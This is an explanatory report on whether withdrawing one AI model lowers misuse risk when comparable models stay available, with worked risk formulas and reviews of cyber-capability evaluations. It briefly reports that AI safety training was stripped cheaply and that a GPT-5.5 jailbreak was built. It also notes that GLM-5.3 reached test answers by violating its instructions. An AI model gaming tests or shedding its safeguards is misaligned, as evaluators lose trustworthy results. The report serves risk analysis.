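# Does withdrawing one AI model reduce risk when comparable models remain available?

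## What withdrawal and marginal risk mean

If a developer or a government shuts off an AI model because people could use it to break into computer networks or build a weapon, how much does the danger fall when other models that offer much the same help stay online? These models are general-purpose systems that write text and software and carry out long tasks on request. Several companies sell models of similar ability and others give theirs away, so when one model is withdrawn, competing models usually remain available. This was the case in June 2026, when the US company Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer to comply with a government order and kept its other models running (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

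### Closed and open-weight models

A model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Whether anyone can later withdraw the model depends on what the developer does with the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access. Some models are unavailable to outsiders, many are available to the public through an app or a programming interface, and some have weights that the developer publishes for download, occasionally with the training data and code. Here, a closed model is one that runs only on servers that its developer or the developer's partners control. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos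 and Reddel, 2025) points out that this label overstates how open they are, since many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code.

Developers use safeguards to make their models harder to misuse. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for patterns of abuse and ban the accounts responsible. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past some of these safeguards. The developer of a closed model can keep all of them running because every request passes through servers it controls. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the provider can also block a user at any time. People who download a model get only the safeguards trained into its weights, and further training can remove those. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama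 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. It also cites a team that removed protections from a closed model through the service that lets customers retrain it. The developer of a closed model can still intervene after this happens.

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once they have released it. People who have the file can run it on their own machines, copy it and share it, and the developer can neither see nor stop this. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a developer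 can open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release.

Someone who has a model's file may not be able to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware took at least eight specialist chips, costing $200,000 or more. People can also rent the hardware, pay a company to host the model, or use a small derivative that fits on a personal computer. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the capability lag, the time between the first model reaching a level of ability and a later model matching it, at only several months.

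Withdrawal means taking a model that is already in use out of service for all or nearly all its users. It does not include declining to release a model, banning one customer, or tightening the filters while the model keeps running. Withdrawal is part of ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists recall from the market among the options for a developer that still finds the risk unacceptable after adding protections. Many large developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous abilities trigger which protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these policies set thresholds at which a developer may pause deployment. These measures work only for closed models, and a government that shuts one off may leave in place an open-weight model that nobody can shut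 off.

### Absolute and marginal risk

To say how much danger a withdrawal removes, one has to say compared with what. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, separate absolute risk, the total amount of risk, from marginal risk, which is a difference:

marginal risk = risk in the situation of interest − risk in the baseline

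The baseline is the situation the analyst chooses to compare against. The absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. Differences are easier to measure because researchers can give one group of people a model and another group only a search engine, set both the same task and compare the results, without knowing how many people would ever seriously attempt the task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that studies of marginal risk are often called uplift studies.

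The difference should be measured in deaths or dollars, not percentages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The main difficulty is choosing a baseline. Discussions of AI commonly use four: a world without AI, the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and rivals' models. As an invented example, suppose a country would suffer 40 serious network break-ins a year if attackers had no AI, 52 if they had the models of 2023, 57 if the developer's previous model were the best they could get, and 59 if they had the models rivals offer today. The developer then releases a new model, and the number rises to 60.

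| Baseline | Break-ins a year in the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 20 |
| The world of 2023 | 52 | 8 |
| The developer's previous model | 57 | 3 |
| Rivals' current models | 59 | 1 |

The same model can account for twenty break-ins or for one, depending on the baseline, and both figures are correct. Comparing the model with no AI shows what the whole technology has added, including this model. Williams and colleagues also list a similar baseline, which compares the model's performance with that of people on the same task. A baseline set at an earlier date stays fixed as the market changes. Comparing the model with its predecessor isolates what one upgrade changed. The rival baseline measures what the model adds when its competitors are already available. Williams and colleagues call this baseline unusual, and find it hard to imagine an aviation company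 persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Several AI developers nonetheless refer to rivals' models in their safety frameworks.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found developers' policies inconsistent about which one was in use. They worry that under a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe enough compared with the previous one while the total risk becomes unacceptable. In the invented country, successive models could each add a break-in or two, raising the figure from 40 to 60 without any single developer having to report more than a small increase. The *International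 AI Safety Report* of 2025 therefore recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of total risk before comparing marginal risks.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether a post-AI baseline should include the company's own existing models or only those of competitors, and whether it should count models that competitors are expected to release. Counting expected releases could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do the same.

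### A framework for open models

The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through a debate over open-weight models. In 2023 a US executive order called for a Department of Commerce report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. Some researchers warned that such models would help people make bioweapons or run scams, and others replied that much of the same information was already on the web. A policy brief summarized in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recommended comparing open models with closed models or older technologies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that advice into a six-step procedure.

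The analyst first defines the threat by identifying who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defenses already in place, such as spam filters that catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models add to that risk, assess how easily new or adapted defenses could cope with the addition, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that these six could not by themselves show that open models had raised the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

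They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can retrain open image models to depict a particular person and can easily get around the guardrails. They judged it low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools. The second judgment applies to the models of early 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models and defenses improved. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic believed by June 2026 that the US government's concerns about Fable 5 included help with finding vulnerabilities.

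The framework addresses whether publishing a model's weights adds enough danger, when closed models and search engines already exist, to justify restricting publication. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but it wanted the government to build the capacity to monitor and act. Kapoor and colleagues stated that their procedure could not settle a release decision alone. It does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it covers only dangers already identified.

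### From release to removal

The same subtraction can be used for a withdrawal, since Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones. The baseline is then a world without this one model but with every other model still in place, including the developer's others. The risk that the withdrawal removes is the current risk minus the risk in that world. In the invented country, this is one break-in a year (the bottom row of the table).

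But that row describes a world that never had the new model, which may differ from a world that had the model and lost it. Before a release, a model's users can only be forecast, but a withdrawn model already has users with accounts, habits and half-finished work, who must move to an alternative or stop. A withdrawal can affect many people. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* quotes Anthropic describing Fable 5 as "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", although the public had been able to use it for only three days. An alternative's diversion share is the fraction of the withdrawn model's use that moves to it.

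Some of the people who lose access depend on the model for good purposes. Kapoor and colleagues observed that scientists can't repeat their experiments when developers retire closed models. After a withdrawal, people presumably keep what they learned from the model or about it, including the knowledge that a certain kind of attack is feasible. Withdrawal is also reversible, unlike an open-weight release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 two weeks after the US government imposed its controls.

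### The argument against withdrawal

The case for thinking that a withdrawal achieves nothing runs as follows.

1. At least one model that remains available is comparable, which means that it gives a user about the same chance of completing the harmful task in question.
2. The people who would have used the withdrawn model will switch to a comparable one.
3. Harm per user stays the same after the switch.
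4. Nobody else changes course: rivals and governments do what they would have done anyway.
5. So the total risk is unchanged.

Premise 4 is usually left unstated. The other premises resemble conditions that Williams and colleagues set out for a related case, in which a developer wants to weaken its safeguards to match a rival's. In that case, the risk of misuse stays the same only if people with bad intentions know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The last condition also matters for withdrawal, because removing one of two equally capable models could lower the risk if people can do more damage with both than with either alone. The premises can also fail in a way that raises the risk, as when users switch to a model with weaker safeguards than the one withdrawn.

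"How to calculate the change in risk" expresses these premises as quantities. "Whether the other models are really comparable" tests premise 1. The evidence on premise 2 covers where people seeking to do harm go when a model is withdrawn, and what happened in other fields when one of several substitutes disappeared. The section on harms that grow with the number of users examines premise 3, and the June 2026 suspension tests the whole argument in a single case. The evidence on premise 4 covers how far developers and governments have already written the argument into safety frameworks and laws, and whether a withdrawal changes what others do.

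## How to calculate the change in risk

The effect of withdrawing a model depends on how many of its users carry on with something else, and on how well that works for them. The calculation below illustrates this with invented figures for a single kind of harm, such as breaking into company networks.

### The formula

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The formula here combines the first two into n, the number of harmful attempts people make each month with model A. It also assumes that every success does the same damage, so it only needs to count successes.

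An attempt with A succeeds with probability p_A, which gives n × p_A successes a month. After the withdrawal, a share d_j of the attempts moves to alternative j, where the probability of success is p_j. The other would-be attackers give up. Adding up over all the alternatives (the symbol Σ) gives:

change in successes per month = n × (Σ d_j p_j − p_A)

A negative result means the withdrawal lowers the risk. Attempts that people were already making with other models happen either way, so they cancel out.

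Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month with model A and 2% succeed, so there are 20 successes. After the withdrawal, 70% of the attempts move to model B, which is equally useful, and 30% stop. Of the 700 attempts with B, 14 succeed, so the withdrawal averts six successes a month. The argument against withdrawal assumes that p_B equals p_A and that the diversion share is 100%. Under those assumptions, all 1,000 attempts would move to B and the withdrawal would avert no successes.

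Now suppose B has weaker safeguards and 4% of attempts with it succeed. The 700 attempts produce 28 successes, eight more than before the withdrawal, because each attempt is twice as likely to succeed and this outweighs the drop in attempts.

Withdrawing model A leaves the number of successful attacks unchanged when d × p_B = p_A, where d is the share of attempts that move to model B, and p_A and p_B are the success rates with each model. The break-even share is therefore p_A/p_B. If p_A is 2% and p_B is 4%, this share is 50%, so the withdrawal raises the risk if more than half of the attempts move to B. When B is no more useful to attackers than A, the break-even share is at least 100%, so switching alone cannot raise the number of successes. With several alternatives, p_B is their average success rate, weighted by the number of attempts that move to each. For example, if 400 of 1,000 attempts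 move to a model with a 2% success rate and 300 move to one with a 4% rate, there are 8 + 12 = 20 successes, as many as before.

It is odd that attackers in the case with 28 successes were using A if B doubles their chances. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may pick a well-known model over a more dangerous one, and that switching can take effort. A withdrawal therefore raises the risk in this way only if it pushes people to find a tool they had overlooked or avoided. This seems more likely for casual attackers than for well-informed ones, who would probably have moved to B already.

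### People who carry on without AI

Some of the people who do not move to B will use a search engine and ordinary hacking tools instead of giving up. The formula can treat "no AI" as another alternative, with success probability p_0. If the remaining 300 attempts are made without AI and 0.5% succeed, they add 1.5 successes a month. The break-even share becomes (p_A − p_0)/(p_B − p_0), which is about 43% when B's success rate is 4%.

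*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk without AI. Analysts start from base rates (how often such attacks happened in the past), add case studies and incident reports, and have an expert in the field review the figures. To check one reviewer, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him.

The number of people who give up also depends on how good the alternative is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a method for a developer deciding whether its safeguards are strong enough. The developer estimates how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, and how much time novices are willing to spend. Together these estimates give the risk without the developer's AI assistant. The developer then repeats the calculation with the assistant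 available, adding the time users would need to get around its safeguards, and subtracts the first result from the second.

An analyst could use the same method for a withdrawal by comparing the risk when A and its rivals are available with the risk when only the rivals are. The analyst would then calculate the diversion share instead of assuming it. If a job takes one month with A and three months with B, anyone willing to spend only two months drops out when A is withdrawn. A weak alternative therefore lowers the risk in two ways, because fewer people persist and a smaller share of them succeed. With a more useful alternative, fewer people drop out, and some who had never tried with A may start.

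### Where the diversion share comes from

The diversion share is adapted from the diversion ratio, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. If the price of one product rises and some customers stop buying it, the diversion ratio is the fraction of them who switch to a particular rival product. A high ratio means the two products compete closely, so a company that owned both could raise prices more easily.

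Withdrawing a model is more like removing a product from sale than raising its price, and customers can switch to different alternatives in the two cases. Conlon and Mortimer (2019), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, point out that a small price rise drives away only the most price-sensitive customers, while a removal forces everyone to choose again. In their analysis of car sales, the two measures of switching differed by about 40% on average across all the alternatives. Similarly, users who leave when a developer tightens its filters may not switch to the same alternatives as users who lose the model altogether.

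Conlon and Mortimer also ran an experiment in which they removed four popular snacks, one at a time, from 66 vending machines in Chicago office buildings for about two and a half to three weeks. They estimated that when Snickers bars were missing, about 16% of the people who would have bought one chose a Twix and 23% bought nothing. Economists call buying nothing the "outside good", and in the AI case it corresponds to giving up.

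A common shortcut is to assume that customers spread over the remaining products in proportion to market share. If A has 40% of the market and B has 30%, withdrawing A would send half of its users (30/60) to B. When Conlon and Mortimer tested the shortcut on simulated data about breakfast cereals, it overstated how many customers would leave the market (more than half, compared with about a third in a fuller model) and understated how many would move to the closest substitute.

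Some evidence on how ordinary users switch between models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of several competitors' models showed no obvious drop. A larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern for Anthropic's Sonnet models generally. It also found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Most customers evidently still did not switch to them, since open-weight models stayed below 30% of OpenRouter's traffic.

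These studies cover the arrival of new models, while *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines public code changes in applications that had relied on retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the changes that named a replacement moved to a newer model from the same company. Only 8% switched to another provider, and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first.

Ordinary users of a withdrawn model would probably try the same developer's other models first. If those are less capable and have equally strong safeguards, p_j will be lower than p_A. But a routine retirement usually comes with a successor that is at least as good, whereas a developer that withdraws its most dangerous model may have only weaker ones left. Attackers may also be less likely than paying customers to stay with the developer, since anyone it keeps refusing or banning has a reason to look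 elsewhere.

### Adding time

So far B has been at least as useful as A. Suppose instead that A is more useful than any alternative, and that only 0.5% of attempts with the best alternative succeed. If 70% of the attempts still move to that alternative, 3.5 successes a month remain and the withdrawal averts 16.5. This reduction lasts until a comparable model becomes available. If that takes four months, the withdrawal averts 4 × 16.5 = 66 successes.

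The analyst applies the formula to each month separately, using the alternatives available that month, and adds up the results. The calculation covers only the part of the capability lag that remains on the day of the withdrawal. If A had already been in use for three of the four months, one month would be left, and the withdrawal would avert 16.5 successes before the comparable model arrived. The result therefore depends heavily on the measured lags, which the next section covers.

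The later effect depends on the new model. If it is exactly as useful as A and 30% of the would-be attackers still stay away, the withdrawal still prevents six successes a month. If they all come back, it prevents no more. If the new model has weak safeguards and a 4% success rate, a diversion share of 70% means eight extra successes a month, which would cancel the earlier reduction of 66 in a little over eight months. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of A's users would have found the new model even if A had stayed in service.

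Withdrawal may also postpone some harm rather than prevent it. People abandon 1,200 attempts during the four months. If they later make all of them with a comparable model, 2% succeed, and these 24 successes reduce the net gain from 66 to 42. If defenders use the delay to fix enough weaknesses to halve that success rate, only 12 succeed.

### What defenders and ordinary users lose

The people who protect networks may use A too, for instance to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Losing it can make every attack on their systems more likely to succeed, including attacks by people who never used A. If m is the total number of attacks on these systems each month, and e is the increase in the probability of success when defenders lose A, the formula becomes:

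change in successes per month = n × (Σ d_j p_j − p_A) + m × e

Suppose there are 10,000 such attacks a month. If B is as useful as A and 70% of A's attackers move to it, the withdrawal prevents six successful attacks. That gain would be canceled if defenders' loss of A raised the success rate of the 10,000 attacks by 0.06 percentage points. If the alternatives are much weaker and the withdrawal prevents 16.5 successful attacks, the rate would have to rise by 0.165 points. A small loss to each defender can therefore outweigh the gain.

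Defenders can also switch models, but they may be slow. In Kim's data, an estimated 82% of the code changes that moved an application off a retired model came after the shutdown date. Only 9% of these late changes came within a week, and 27% within a month. Not all of the applications had stopped working. Reviewers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to software in use and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Some failures were also hard to notice, as when an application for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

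Kim estimated that 89% of companies' moves away from Anthropic's retired models happened after the shutdown, even with 60 to 114 days' notice. For an OpenAI service with a year's notice, the figure was 13%. A withdrawal on safety grounds may come with no notice. An attacker who types requests into a chat window can presumably switch the same day, while a security team whose tools are built around the withdrawn model may need weeks.

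Withdrawing A also hurts people who used it for ordinary work. Comparing their loss with the averted attacks requires a common unit, such as money. Suppose ordinary users are $30 million a month worse off with their next-best option. If the withdrawal averts six successful attacks a month, it is worth that cost only if each attack would have done more than $5 million of damage. If it averts 16.5, the threshold falls to about $1.8 million per attack.

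A good substitute for A usually reduces both the loss to ordinary users and the number of attacks that the withdrawal averts. Knowing that a comparable model remains available is therefore not enough to decide whether a withdrawal is worthwhile. Attackers and ordinary users may also need different things from a model. If the substitute is excellent for office work but poor at breaking into networks, withdrawing A would avert attacks with little loss to ordinary users.

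### Which inputs matter most

In the table's base case, the withdrawal averts six successes a month, given 1,000 attempts a month, a 2% success rate with either model, a diversion share of 70% and no loss to defenders. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Range | Successes averted per month | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with A (n) | 100 to 10,000 | 0.6 to 60 | A's developer, in part |
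| Diversion share (d) | 40% to 100% | 12 to 0 | Several developers together, in part |
| Success rate with B (p_B) | 0.5% to 4% | 16.5 to −8 | Testers with access to both models |
| Defenders' loss (e), with 10,000 attacks | 0 to 0.1 points | 6 to −4 | Security companies, roughly |

The number of attempts, n, greatly affects the size of the benefit, but it can't turn a benefit into a harm unless the calculation includes the defenders' loss. This helps because n is hard to estimate. A's developer sees only the misuse it detects. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the inputs for one kind of ransomware attack, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Calculating the total harm averted, or weighing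 the attacks averted against the loss to defenders, still requires an estimate of n.

For attackers who either switch or give up, whether withdrawal raises or lowers risk depends on the diversion share and the ratio of p_B to p_A. Testers can estimate this ratio by running an uplift study that compares A with B instead of with a search engine, even if they don't know how often real attacks succeed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such comparisons could be valuable for judging marginal risk. But according to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the available alternatives.

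Testers also have to choose the task carefully, because two models can look almost equal on a single step of an attack but differ widely over the whole attack. Murray and colleagues break an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and multiply the probabilities of success because the attacker needs every step to work. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and B's chance of success at each is 90% of A's. B's overall chance is then 0.9^10, or about 35%, of A's. The success rate falls from 2% to 0.7%, and with a diversion share of 70% the withdrawal averts about 15 successes a month instead of six.

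The diversion share is harder to measure. Rival developers could look for a rise in misuse after a withdrawal, but AI use is growing so fast that misuse might have risen anyway. Daily traffic on OpenRouter grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, according to Fradkin. Conlon and Mortimer had a milder version of this problem, because sales happened to be high in the weeks when they removed products from vending machines. Their first estimate was that 42% of Snickers buyers had switched to Kellogg's snacks. The estimate fell to 8% when they accounted for every product in the machines and required the shares to add up to 100%.

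Records from only one rival could be misleading in the same way, so developers would have to pool what they know about suspicious accounts. Even then, they would miss people who switched to running an open-weight model on their own machines.

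## Whether the other models are really comparable

The first premise of the argument against withdrawal is that at least one remaining model is comparable, with p_B close to p_A. Attackers don't publish their success rates, so people judge this premise from tests, and two models can score similarly on one test and very differently on another.

### What a match can mean

In 2026 Z.ai compared its open-weight model GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June suspension. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the results. The models scored about the same on CyberGym, where a model reads a description of a known software flaw and has to write code that crashes the program (84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5). But Mythos 5 did much better on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component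 into working attacks, scoring 78.0% to GLM-5.3's 54.4%. It also completed 247 tasks in a six-hour test on ExploitGym, a similar benchmark, while GLM-5.3 completed 130.

The tie on CyberGym probably reflects the benchmark more than the models. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models by the research group Epoch AI, describes CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning the best models already score about as high as any model can. Some of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague for any model to act on. A stronger model therefore has little room to pull ahead.

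An index that averages many benchmarks depends less on any one of them, but the average can hide differences that matter to an attacker. For example, one model might be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, while a second is the reverse, and both could have the same average. Only the second would be much use to someone who already knows about a flaw and needs a working attack.

Matching another model on a whole attack is harder than matching it on the parts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models both on short separate tasks and on long simulated attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then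 stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

A weaker model can still be good enough for a particular crime. Browser makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before their users receive the update, so attackers have a short time to study the fix and attack people who don't have it yet. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Withdrawing a stronger model might make little difference to this kind of attack, even though GLM-5.3 scores much lower on exploit benchmarks.

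### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

The most influential claim that two models were comparable came from AISI, which tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and judged them similar in cyber ability. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and restricted it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes the aim of the restriction as reducing the risks of broad access. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later that month.

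AISI used 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people with some technical background to tasks for experts. They are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They test skills such as working out how a program functions without its source code, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on the expert tasks 71.4% of the time (±8.0 points) and Mythos Preview 68.6% (±8.7). *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, adds that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.4% of the time.

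The longer test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between sections and reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5.5 finished the attack twice and Mythos Preview three times.

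A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new results, including some for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI reports that every model except the newer Mythos Preview failed all its attempts at Cooling Tower.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
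| Expert tasks | 71.4% (±8.0) | 68.6% (±8.7) |
| The Last Ones, April | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |
| Cooling Tower, May | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 (newer version) |

The ranges for the expert tasks overlap, at about 63% to 79% for GPT-5.5 and 60% to 77% for Mythos Preview, so the test did not show which model was better. It did not show that they are equal either. GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 points higher, with a margin of error of about 12 points if the two errors are independent, so it could be almost 15 points better than Mythos Preview or 9 points worse. A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow this range, because both models attempted the same tasks. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, gave its score on expert tasks as 73%, so the two published scores for that model differ by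 more than the 2.8 points between the models.

Ten attempts provide even less information. A model with a true success rate of 20% will succeed at least three times in ten in about a third of such trials, and one with a true rate of 40% will succeed two or fewer times in about a sixth of them. Results of two and three could come from models whose success rates differ by a factor of two in either direction. That much uncertainty matters because the ratio of success rates determines whether the calculation shows a withdrawal helping or hurting. The result of six against three in May isn't conclusive either. If the models were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time.

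By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 30% one takes roughly 300 attempts with each model. AISI puts the price of one full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 300 attempts with it would cost around $25,000. A government deciding whether to shut off a model with millions of users could afford this.

More attempts would not fix every problem. Both models succeeded almost every time on the six longest of AISI's narrow tasks, so those tasks could not show which was better. AISI also found that recent models benefit especially from larger token budgets and would probably have improved further beyond the limits it set. Two models that perform equally well under a limit may therefore perform differently when a well-funded attacker removes it. The simulated networks also have no defenders watching them, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms,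 so one model might be much better than another at staying hidden without scoring higher.

These tests measure what a model can do, but a user's chance of success also depends on the model's safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's warning that its results don't necessarily reflect what the public can get from the model. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The ability AISI measured may be a fair guide to p_B for a skilled attacker, but it probably overstates p_B for a casual one.

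### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI published its review in June 2026, when some commentators were arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated. The review distinguishes between two abilities that an attacker needs, vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) and exploit development (turning a known weakness into a way to break in).

For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Although these intervals overlap too, Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at exploit development because it did far better on new benchmarks that were still hard enough to separate the best models.

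The review gives two reasons why people had thought the models were comparable. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were nearly saturated. Some of the published scores also came from an early version of Mythos Preview, from partway through development, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing's members received a later, stronger version. Anyone who claims that two models are comparable therefore has to specify the versions, because a developer can improve a model without changing its name.

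The evidence on vulnerability discovery is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations published 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already been using several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

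If this is right, then in the spring of 2026 it was fairly plausible that the other models were comparable for finding flaws, but much less plausible that they were comparable for exploiting them.

### What small open models can find

A stronger version of the claim is that even small, cheap open-weight models can do what Mythos Preview did. It comes from an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model, extracted the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Most of them failed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, but one small open-weight model recovered the whole chain of reasoning.

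Choosing which code to give the models was a large part of finding the flaw. An attacker who doesn't know where the flaw is has to search thousands of files, and Fort says the experiment does not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw unaided. False alarms are also a problem, because an attacker learns little from a model that reports a flaw in both the broken and the repaired code. Fort later ran six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one correctly called it safe every time, and three reported a flaw in every run.

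Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder version of the test. Semgrep, which also sells tools for checking code, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. Three were leading closed models and two were open-weight or described as such. None got either flaw completely right. When given only the function containing the flaw, the models did much better, though still not reliably. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, so the experiment can't show how often it would have succeeded with the same short prompt and eight tries.

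Many people read too much into AISLE's result. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) called a smaller, cheaper model "just as good", but said the user had to supply more scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software and instructions around a model that decide which code it looks at, run its suggestions and check the results. Fort argues that most of the value lies in this surrounding system, and that a cheap model that scans everything can make up for being less capable. A skilled group that has built such a system could probably replace a withdrawn model with little loss, while a novice who depends on the model to do the whole job could not. Two models can therefore be comparable for one attacker but not for another, so p_B/p_A needs a separate estimate for each group.

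A high score can also overstate what a model can do, because a shortcut that works in a test may not exist in a real network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular. In separate tests, it reached correct answers by violating its instructions.

### How long the lag is

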